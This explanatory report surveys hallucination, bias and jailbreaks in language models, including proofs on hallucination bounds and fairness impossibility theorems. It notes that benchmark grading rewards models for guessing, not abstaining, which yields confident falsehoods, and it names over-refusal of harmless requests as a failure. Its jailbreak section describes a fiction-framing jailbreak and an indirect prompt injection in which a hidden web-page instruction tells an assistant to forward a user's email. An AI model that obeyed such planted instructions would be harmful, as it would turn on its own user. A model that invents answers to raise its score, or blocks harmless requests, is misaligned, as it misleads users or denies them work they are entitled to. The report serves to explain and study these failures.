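# Hallucination, bias and jailbreaks in advanced AI: why they persist and whether they grow with capability

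## What the three failures are and how they could persist

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do many tools for writing code, searching documents and sorting job applications. The models have improved fast, but they still state falsehoods as fact (hallucination) and treat people differently by race, gender or dialect (bias), and users can still talk them into breaking the rules their developers set (jailbreaking). These failures have different causes and testers measure them in different ways, so evidence that one is getting better or worse is weak evidence about the other two.

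### Hallucination

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI reports that its researchers asked a popular chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) argues that hallucination counts should exclude replies that express doubt, because a reader who sees doubt knows to look the answer up. This rule excludes both abstentions, such as "I don't know", and hedged answers, such as "possibly 1998, but check". Not everyone follows it, and the field has no agreed definition of hallucination.

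Kim and colleagues also propose a test for sorting the confident errors. The tester rewords the question several times without adding any hints. If some wording produces the right answer, the model had the knowledge and misapplied it. They call this a "semantic illusion", after the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People say "two", although they know it was Noah. If no wording works, the knowledge is probably missing or out of reach, and they call the error a "confabulation". The result depends on how many wordings the tester tries, since one more could always produce the right answer. The distinction is still useful because rewording the question may fix a semantic illusion, while a confabulation probably needs new information.

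An error that a model copies from its source can look much like a hallucination. For example, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it describes the Tokyo games of 2021. That is wrong, because Paris had hosted the games since. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does not count this as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training text. Its standard is consistency with the source, which can be the training text or a document that the user supplies. A true answer can therefore be a hallucination. If a document places the 2024 games in Cape Town and the user asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true but inconsistent with the source. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) makes a related distinction between falsehoods that recur because the training data contain a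 myth or an outdated fact and inventions that are closer to random.

These distinctions are hard to apply. Outside testers rarely know what a model's training text contained, and a test that compares answers with a key scores errors copied from that text the same as invented ones.

### Bias

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to rank many pairs of rental applicants. The applicants in each pair have the same income, references and rental history, but one has a name more common among Black Americans, and the chatbot tends to rank that applicant lower. This is an example of bias, a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes people that depends on their group and not on relevant facts. One low ranking would not show bias, because a model's output varies from run to run.

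Bias covers descriptions as well as decisions. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, separate representational harms, such as stereotyping, insulting language or a system that simply works worse for some groups, from allocational harms, meaning direct or indirect discrimination. They also set out two formal standards of fairness. For group fairness, choose an outcome measure M, such as the share of applications that the model approves. For any two groups G and G′, the standard then requires

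|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap that one is willing to tolerate. Individual fairness compares people instead of groups: the more alike two people are in the respects that matter for the task, the more alike their chances of each outcome must be.

The two standards can conflict. If one group has lower incomes on average, a model that uses only income can treat similar applicants alike and still approve the groups at different rates. In a paired audit, an experimenter submits matched profiles that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name. This comes closer to testing individual fairness. No systematic gap in the results is acceptable, because the profiles are identical in everything relevant.

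Treating groups differently is sometimes justified. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from American law. The compulsory military draft applies only to men. A shop that bans headwear can refuse a baseball cap at an interview but may have to accept a hijab. A synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. A model that ignores group membership in such cases gives a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues cite the racially diverse Nazis that Google's Gemini produced as a well-known instance, and they want models to differentiate only where the context calls for it. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that such failures may occur because a model that can recognise the relevant difference still falls back on equal treatment, the simpler rule.

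A bias test can include factual questions, such as who may legally be drafted, and questions of values, such as whether employers should make extra efforts to recruit from an under-represented group. A model's score on the second kind depends on whose values the test's designers chose, however bias is defined.

### Jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. It may be part of the model, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests, or it may be a classifier, a separate automated system that screens inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a chatbot might refuse to tell a user how to get into a neighbour's locked house, but give the instructions when the user asks for a burglary scene for a novel, with realistic technical detail.

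Prompt injection is a different attack, though the software blogger Willison (2024) complains that people keep using the name for jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, someone hides hostile instructions in material that the model will read. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page contains an instruction, invisible to the user, to forward the user's email. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. In the terminology of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, a jailbreak comes from the system's primary user, while an "indirect" prompt injection comes through an outside resource that the attacker controls. Injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel, so a sentence on a web page can act as a command.

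### How an assistant is made

The stages below follow the outline that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give for current systems.

Developers first collect an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet, and filter it. They then train a program to predict text, a stage called pre-training. The program receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the program's numerical settings, called weights, to make the actual continuation a little more probable. After a great many repetitions, the program is a base model. It has absorbed a lot of grammar, fact and opinion, but it only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as an exam paper would.

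Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. NIST illustrates this with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and developers trained the base model to imitate those answers. People also compared alternative answers, and the developers used these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they adjusted the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Developers now add automatic ratings for tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics or programming problems, where a computer can reward the right answer.

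In the last stage, developers put the model inside a product with a chat window, safeguards and perhaps web search. They often layer the safeguards, so a harmful request has to get past an input classifier, the model's own refusals and an output classifier.

Hallucination can begin in pre-training, the first of these stages. The training text isn't labelled true or false, so the model learns what plausible statements look like. OpenAI points out that errors in things that follow patterns, such as spelling, disappear as models grow, but a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns. Later stages should teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but OpenAI argues that the usual grading rewards guessing. A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" scores nothing, so a model that guesses scores higher on average. Errors can also arise during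 use, when a model misreads a document the user supplied.

Bias can enter a model in at least two ways during pre-training. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) distinguishes whose language the training text contains from what the text expresses about people. If a group's dialect is scarce in the data, the model will predict that dialect less accurately and serve its speakers less well. The model will also reproduce harmful ideas about a group that the data often repeat. Post-training can correct some of this bias, but it can also add to it, because the people who rate answers make errors and have prejudices of their own. Bengio and colleagues describe raters' approval as a flawed stand-in for good behaviour.

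Jailbreaks become possible only when developers add safeguards. A base model has learned harmful information along with everything else, but it has no trained refusals to bypass. Training can include only so many examples of requests to refuse, and users can phrase a request in endlessly many ways. Classifiers have the same limitation because they also learn from a finite set of examples.

### Four meanings of "persistent"

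When someone writes that one of these failures persists, the sentence can carry any of four claims:

- The failure still occurs in the newest models.
- It is as strong as before on the same test.
- It grows with capability.
- It cannot be removed in principle.

Claims that a failure still occurs, is as strong as before, grows with capability, or is impossible to eliminate need very different evidence. A single well-documented example from a current model establishes that a failure still occurs. Showing that it is as strong as before requires running the old test on the new model under the same conditions. Growth with capability is harder to establish because it requires comparing weaker and stronger models. A new release usually differs from the last one in its data, post-training and safeguards as well as its ability, so a trend over release dates may have little to do with capability. Impossibility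 requires an argument or a proof, and repeated failures to fix the problem are not enough to establish it.

A failure can still occur without being as strong as before, growing with capability or being impossible to remove. Suppose a developer puts the same 1,000 questions to three models, each more capable than the last. The oldest gives 300 false answers, the next 120 and the newest 40. Hallucination still occurs in the newest model, but it is weaker than before and, on this test, shrinks as capability grows. Now suppose the developer adds a rule that the system may answer only by copying from a database that people have checked, and must otherwise say "I don't know". If the database is right and the copying is exact, the false answers stop. OpenAI's position is similar. The company reports that its newer models hallucinate less but still do it, and it denies that hallucination is inevitable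 because a model can abstain.

The rule in the example has a drawback: it makes the system leave many questions unanswered. The other failures have equally crude cures. A model that refuses every request cannot be jailbroken, but it also blocks harmless requests, a failure called over-refusal. A model that gives every applicant the same score passes any paired audit but doesn't help the landlord. So an impossibility claim is interesting only if it concerns models that remain useful, and much depends on how useful they have to be.

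A falling rate also does not guarantee less harm. If the share of false answers halves while use of a chatbot grows tenfold, people get five times as many false answers. Jailbreaks may become rarer but each may do more harm, because a more capable model can give more dangerous help.

### Average cases and worst cases

Hallucination and bias are usually measured as averages. For hallucination, testers write questions that resemble ordinary use and calculate the rate of false answers, though tests differ in the denominator they use. For bias, they compare average outcomes between matched groups. One more bad answer among thousands hardly changes either figure, and nobody chooses the inputs to make the model fail.

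A jailbreaker does exactly that. The attacker picks the input, sees the result and tries again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a thousand, a tester who makes a hundred attempts will most likely see none succeed and may think the safeguard is sound. An attacker who makes a thousand attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers should do better than the formula predicts, since they learn from their failures, and they can pass on a wording that works to people with no skill. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, accordingly separates safety under ordinary use from safety under deliberate attack.

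Testers can still compute an average for jailbreaks by running a fixed collection of known attacks and reporting the share that succeed. This compares two models fairly on those attacks, but it can mislead about new attacks, because a developer may have trained the newer model against that collection. A more natural measure is how many hours, attempts or dollars a skilled person needs to get through, and whether the result is one harmful answer or a technique that unlocks a whole class of them. Developers get these figures from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with permission so that its makers can fix what they find.

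This makes "still occurs" a very low bar for jailbreaks. Checking only whether anyone got through would treat a safeguard that a teenager defeats in a minute the same as one that takes a team of specialists several weeks to defeat.

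## Proofs about hallucination

Several groups of researchers have tried to determine by proof whether hallucination must persist. One line of work uses statistics to derive a minimum error rate for base models from the gaps in their training text. Another uses computability theory to find limits on what any program could get right. Neither rules out an assistant that says "I don't know" when it should, though popular articles have cited the computability results as evidence that hallucinations can't be stopped.

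### From writing to classifying

Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang released the technical paper behind OpenAI's account in September 2025. They replace the question of why models write falsehoods with the older and better understood question of why classifiers make mistakes. They reason that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones.

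No theorem can show that every model hallucinates, because a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that recites an error-free training text word for word. The proof has to concern models that do what they are pre-trained to do, which is to produce text with the same frequencies as real text.

The assumptions favor the model. The finite set of plausible texts consists of valid texts V, which include honest abstentions, and errors E. Developers draw the training text from a distribution p that never produces an error, although the sample can miss many true facts. The base model, p̂, is also a probability distribution over the plausible texts.

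Now imagine a large pile of labelled examples. Half of them come from p and carry the label "valid". The other half are errors, which the tester picks uniformly at random. Any language model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise to call it an error. The theorem is that, for any such p and any base model p̂,

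err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the pile that the sorting rule gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and of errors.
- δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts in T and how often p does.

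The proof treats the rule's two kinds of mistake separately. An error that the rule mistakes for a valid text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The rule's other mistakes are valid texts to which the model gives a probability of at most 1/|E|. The total probability the model gives to all texts at or below this threshold is within δ of their total probability in real text. Very little of the model's total can fall on valid texts, since there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must fall on errors.

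As an example of the theorem, suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday. Ignoring leap years and abstentions, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule calls every date an error. It misclassifies only the valid date, which makes up half of the test examples, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's real error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

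The theorem is informative only when δ is small, which it should be for a base model. Suppose the texts in T make up 70% of real text but the model gives them only 60% of its probability. Raising all their probabilities by a common factor would make the model a better predictor, and pre-training is a search for such improvements. OpenAI's paper makes this precise by showing that δ equals the slope of the training loss as that factor varies, so δ should be close to zero at the end of successful training.

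### Facts that appear once

The bound is high where the sorting rule does badly, as it does on facts that follow no pattern. An earlier theorem estimated how often a model encounters such facts that were not in its training data. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence about what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, where, and why. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a chatbot that makes up the whole sentence is almost certainly writing something false.

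Their estimate relies on a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 1,000 sightings, and 200 of them are of species that appear in the log only once. Then about 20% of future sightings should be of species not yet in the log. Kalai and Vempala apply this method to facts and prove that a calibrated model hallucinates arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

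OpenAI's paper recovers this result from the classification theorem and extends it to models that answer questions and may abstain. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, which nature has picked at random, so that no other fact gives a clue to it. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method then satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. The term min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and δ is the same gap as before, adapted to questions.

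If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should therefore err on at least about 20% of birthday questions. With 100 million training examples, the theorem's correction terms lower this bound by roughly 2 percentage points, which leaves 18% minus δ. With one million, they lower it by more than 12 points, so the theorem gives a strong bound only when there is a lot of training data.

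The model may remember every birthday that appeared only once in its training text. The number of these birthdays matters because it estimates how often a question will concern a birthday the text never gave, which the model has to guess. The paper also proves that the bound is nearly as high as it could be. A method that memorises every fact in its data and guesses about the rest, abstaining only as often as real text does, is perfectly calibrated and errs at about the singleton rate. The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people, so a celebrity whose birthday appears a thousand times counts a thousand times in the denominator. The error rate likewise applies to users who ask about people as often as the training text mentions them, and users who asked mostly about obscure people would see more errors.

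This argument doesn't cover many real hallucinations. Book and article titles usually appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to invent them, yet chatbots are notorious for fake references. There is also no statistical reason for a model to misreport a document it has been given, since it could check its answer against the text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is the version of the OpenAI paper that *Nature* published in April 2026. It suggests that poor models could be the cause of the fake references, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

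Errors from poor models should become rarer as models improve. In an example from the 2025 paper, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. But reasoning cannot reveal a stranger's birthday, and Kalai and Vempala expect even an ideal "super-intelligent" model to hallucinate if its goal is to predict text.

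More training data might reduce hallucinations about birthdays. Kalai and Vempala argue that in many datasets a constant fraction of entities appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows. This doesn't rule out improvement, because the bound depends on once-seen facts as a share of all training examples, and that share can fall even while the fraction of entities holds steady. Whether it falls fast enough to matter is an empirical question about the text developers collect.

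Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by experiment. They used simple models that predict each word from the few before it, and also gave larger language models examples in the prompt. They varied how many facts appeared only once, then held that number fixed and changed the calibration by giving some training examples extra weight. Kalai and colleagues say the results largely corroborate the theory. These controlled tests on artificial data support the mechanism, but they don't show how much of a commercial chatbot's hallucination it explains.

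The theorems tie hallucination to calibration, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that making a model badly calibrated is not enough to prevent hallucination. They use Kalai and Vempala's original setting, where true statements are rare among plausible ones and nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement likelier to be true than another. There, any model that puts probability on statements outside its training text will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether it is calibrated or not. If at most K of the |U| unseen statements are true, and K is tiny compared with |U|, then a new statement is almost certainly false.

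One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds also weakened as the training text grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would end the problem. Das and Srivastava remove that dependence on size. Their result still depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This excludes inference, such as when a model that has learned to add produces a correct sum it never saw. The theorem therefore applies to facts such as someone's birthday or what they ate for lunch, but not to arithmetic. A model can also still repeat an "I don't know" that appears in its training text.

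### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

All of these bounds concern models that predict or generate text much as pre-training shaped them. An assistant can escape them by abstaining. If the model in the missing-birthday example answers "I don't know" every time, it never errs. Because it always abstains while real text about that birthday gives the date, δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero, so it no longer requires any errors. This is why OpenAI says hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Kalai and Vempala had already warned readers not to take their theorem as proof of inevitability.

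The theorem's definition of "calibration" differs from the ordinary one, which is that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that abstains exactly when it is unsure meets the ordinary definition, but it is badly calibrated under the theorem's definition because it outputs "I don't know" much more often than the phrase appears in real text.

Developers can train models to abstain, but they have not trained the guessing away. OpenAI's researchers blame right-or-wrong grading, under which a guess always beats "I don't know", as with the guessed birthday earlier. Web search doesn't change this, because the model still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing. The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale.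 Even there, an abstention might earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors might earn 5 or 6.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The tester picks a confidence target t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model whose chance of being right is q can expect to score

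q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

by answering, and this is positive exactly when q is greater than t. For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the rule works out as follows.

| Target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

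At t = 0.75, for instance, the sum is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2. The *Nature* version has 3.)

The *Nature* version keeps the theorems, names the proposal "open rubric" evaluation and adds experiments. One compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but if a point were deducted for each wrong answer, it would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and became slightly more accurate than o4-mini, at 21.8% to 20.2%.

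They also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers a question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and says "I don't know" if they don't. With no scoring rule in the prompt, this reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who cared about the accuracy figure would have dropped the remedy. With the scoring rule in the prompt, the remedy raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. But at zero the researchers used a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains, so that result is weaker support for the remedy.

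Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher.

These experiments show that ordinary scoring penalizes a technique that reduces false answers, but not that scoring is why hallucination persists. That claim is about how companies choose what to build and release, and GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample to it, since OpenAI released the model even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy on this test. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that follows a written scoring rule may still apply the wrong threshold for an ordinary user.

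### The computability argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, ask whether any training procedure could produce a model that is right about everything. They represent the truth as a function f, which assigns one correct output f(s) to every input s. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning that some program can compute its output for any input and always finishes. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f(s) for at least one input s.

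The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with any list of models that a program could generate, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and numbers both the models and the possible inputs from 0. It then constructs a truth that each model gets wrong on at least one input. The correct answer for input 0 can be anything except model 0's answer, the correct answer for input 1 can be anything except model 1's, and so on. In this small example the answers are numbers, and the constructed truth adds 1 to each entry on the diagonal.

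| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 7 | **3** |
| Constructed truth | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Model 2 is right about input 0, but every model is wrong on at least one input. If we instead define the correct answer to each input i to differ from the answers of models 0 through i, then model k is wrong on input k and every later input, so every model is wrong infinitely often. The argument also works for a list of one model, so for every computable model there is some computable truth that it gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. This holds for any architecture and any amount of training data.

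The proof's weakness is that it starts with a model and then constructs a ground truth that the model gets wrong, with nothing to connect that ground truth to questions people ask. Xu and colleagues offer more natural examples, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 there are about 10¹⁵ strings, and no model whose running time grows only polynomially with n can finish the list once n is large enough. But a model that ran out of time would not be presenting a falsehood as fact, and it could reply that the list is too long.

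Their formal definition would count that reply as a hallucination, because f(s) is the only correct output. In their discussion they relax this, accepting that a model may decline any number of questions and that one that never answers never hallucinates. They also accept that the theorem for all computable models does not apply when a model gets information about the truth from outside its training examples, such as from a search engine or a database, as many current assistants do. OpenAI's paper answers the broad claim that hallucination is inevitable with an example of a program much like the database system described earlier, plus a calculator.

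### How rare errors can be

The computability theorem also gives no error rate. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem and strengthen it by constructing a single truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. But they argue that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. Suppose users ask question 0 half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from number 20 onwards is wrong about infinitely many questions, but only about one in a million of its answers to users is wrong.

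Suzuki and colleagues prove more generally that a single training method can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes, for any truth and any fixed distribution of questions, given enough training data. The data must consist of questions from that distribution, each with an acceptable answer.

The proof uses a program that memorises the answers in its training data and returns a blank for anything else. The amount of data that guarantees success grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better without assumptions about language or truth, and they don't recommend using theirs. They aim to show that if hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limit proved by the diagonal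 argument.

I find no conflict between this result and the birthday bound.

The two results describe the same quantity at different dataset sizes. If the distribution of questions stays fixed while the data grow without limit, the share of questions about unseen facts and the singleton rate both shrink towards zero. Real training text is finite, so some questions are still about unseen facts, and a base model has to guess the answers.

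### Truth against coverage

The memorising program avoids falsehood by producing very little that is new. Another group of theorems concerns how much a generator must leave out to stay truthful. They build on a game that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. In this game, a "language" is an infinite set of strings, which can represent all the valid statements of some kind. An opponent picks a language from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time, but never gives an example of an invalid string. The player must keep producing new strings, and from some point on all of them must be valid.

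Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the player can succeed for any countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even though the player generally cannot work out which language the opponent picked. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains that their method keeps retreating to more restrictive guesses and may end up producing only a very narrow part of the language. The equivalent chatbot would say only true things but keep to a few safe topics.

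Whether truthfulness requires this narrowness depends on how one measures coverage. One measure puts the strings of the language in a fixed order and takes the share of the first n that the player ever produces. The "lower density" is the lowest level to which this share keeps returning as n grows. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that for every countable collection, the player can avoid errors in the long run and still guarantee a lower density of one half, the best possible guarantee. The same paper finds that truthfulness does conflict with local coverage, which is measured over individual stretches of the ordering, where a player with a good average can still leave large gaps.

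*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) lets the player make errors at a steady rate. For any error rate β above zero and any density α up to one half, it constructs a collection in which a player who errs at rate β can reach density α. In that collection, the player cannot increase coverage by accepting more errors, or get the error rate below β by accepting less coverage. When α is below one half, the collection must be uncountable, because a density of one half is guaranteed for every countable collection. So there is no general rate at which a player can trade accuracy for coverage.

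The player in these results is very different from a chatbot. It answers no questions and cannot say "I don't know", and its output is guaranteed to be valid only after a number of errors that the theorems do not limit. The results make precise a trade-off that developers also face, but they don't show how often a useful assistant would have to give false answers.

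## Proofs and arguments about bias and jailbreaks

No theorem shows that a language model must be prejudiced against any particular group. The best-known impossibility result about bias shows that definitions of fairness conflict whenever groups differ in a certain way. Theorems about jailbreaks are more like the hallucination bounds, but each depends on strong assumptions about the model or what its safeguards can do.

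### How text prediction preserves bias

Suppose that 80% of the training sentences that mention a nurse go on to use "she". A model predicts this text best by giving "she" a probability of about 80%. It learns this pattern in pre-training the same way it learns that "Paris" follows "the capital of France is". If the model then always outputs the most probable word, it exaggerates the pattern by using "she" 100% of the time.

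Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that a trained model can be written as a mixture of distributions, one for each kind of source in its training text. Some sources are polite and others are hostile to certain groups. A base model that predicts text better reproduces both kinds more faithfully, so there is no reason to expect it to lose its biases as it improves.

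Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that developers cannot prevent bias by removing information about groups from ordinary prose in the training text, the way a lender might delete the gender column from a table of applicants. Their example is a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on her trip to South America. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" loses the hint that she went to Brazil. Text also carries indirect signs of group membership, such as dialect, and they cite work in which chatbots easily guessed personal characteristics of Reddit users from their profiles.

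Post-training changes what a model does with these associations. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and assistant versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which share pre-training data. They first asked each version directly whether it agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". The base version gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the assistant version 8.1%.

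The researchers then asked both versions to choose the word pairs themselves. Random pairing would put "black" with the negative word half the time. The base version did so 64.1% of the time and the assistant did so 91.4% of the time, so the assistant showed more bias than the base version in indirect questions, even though its bias had nearly vanished from direct ones. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the assistant's figure was 38.5%, a bias in the opposite direction.

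Sun and colleagues conclude that the assistant answers carefully when it identifies a question as being about race, but often fails to do so when "black" could be a colour. But if the assistant treats "black" as a colour, the 91.4% may partly reflect the fact that many guns are black. The figure was almost the same, 93.6%, when the prompt made clear that the words were colours. The result with names is better evidence about race. Hiring experiments, covered later, have also found reversals.

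*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites earlier work in which explicit bias fell and implicit bias rose as models grew. If this pattern is general, a larger model could do better on direct questions and worse on indirect ones, so whether bias appeared to shrink or grow with capability would depend on the test.

### When fairness criteria conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because black and white defendants with that rating reoffended at similar rates.

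Both findings were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when the second holds, some imbalance in error rates has to follow, because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended and 39% of the white ones. The relevant quantities obey the equation

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group that has the property in question.
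- PPV is precision, the share of the people selected who have the property.
- FNR is the share of people with the property whom the system misses.
- FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of people without the property whom the system selects anyway.

If a program has the same precision and the same false-negative rate for two groups with different base rates, its false-positive rates for them must differ. For example, suppose an employer uses a program to screen 100 applicants from each of two groups. In both groups, the program selects 80% of the qualified applicants, and 80% of the people it selects are qualified.

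| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 80 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified but selected | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

An unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to be selected as one from group B. The employer could equalise these rates by selecting 12 more unqualified people from group B, but then only 16 of the 32 people selected from that group would be qualified, a precision of 50%.

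Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Their first condition is calibration within groups, which means that in each group, 70% of the people who receive a score of 0.7 should have the property. The other two are balance conditions. The average score of people who have the property should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who lack it.

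The proof is short. Let b be a group's base rate, y the average score of its members who have the property, and x the average score of those who lack it. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate:

b·y + (1 − b)·x = b

Unless y is 1, this rearranges to

x/(1 − y) = b/(1 − b)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the left side is the same for both, but the right side differs if the base rates differ. This is a contradiction unless y is 1, in which case x is 0 and the system predicts perfectly. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues note that this applies to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms.

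Better prediction eases the conflict. If precision and detection in the hiring example both rise to 95%, the false-positive rates fall to 5% and 1.25%, and the gap between them shrinks from 15 percentage points to less than 4. But even more capable models will not predict perfectly when the outcome depends on later chance events, such as a borrower falling ill.

The theorem also covers only exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that something similar holds for approximate equality, but Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that allowing small differences between groups makes many solutions possible. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 40%, and the system finds 80% of the qualified people in both groups. It could then have a precision of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in the first group, and 77% and 16% in the second. The groups would differ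 by less than five points on each measure. Bell and colleagues found many such approximate solutions in five real datasets.

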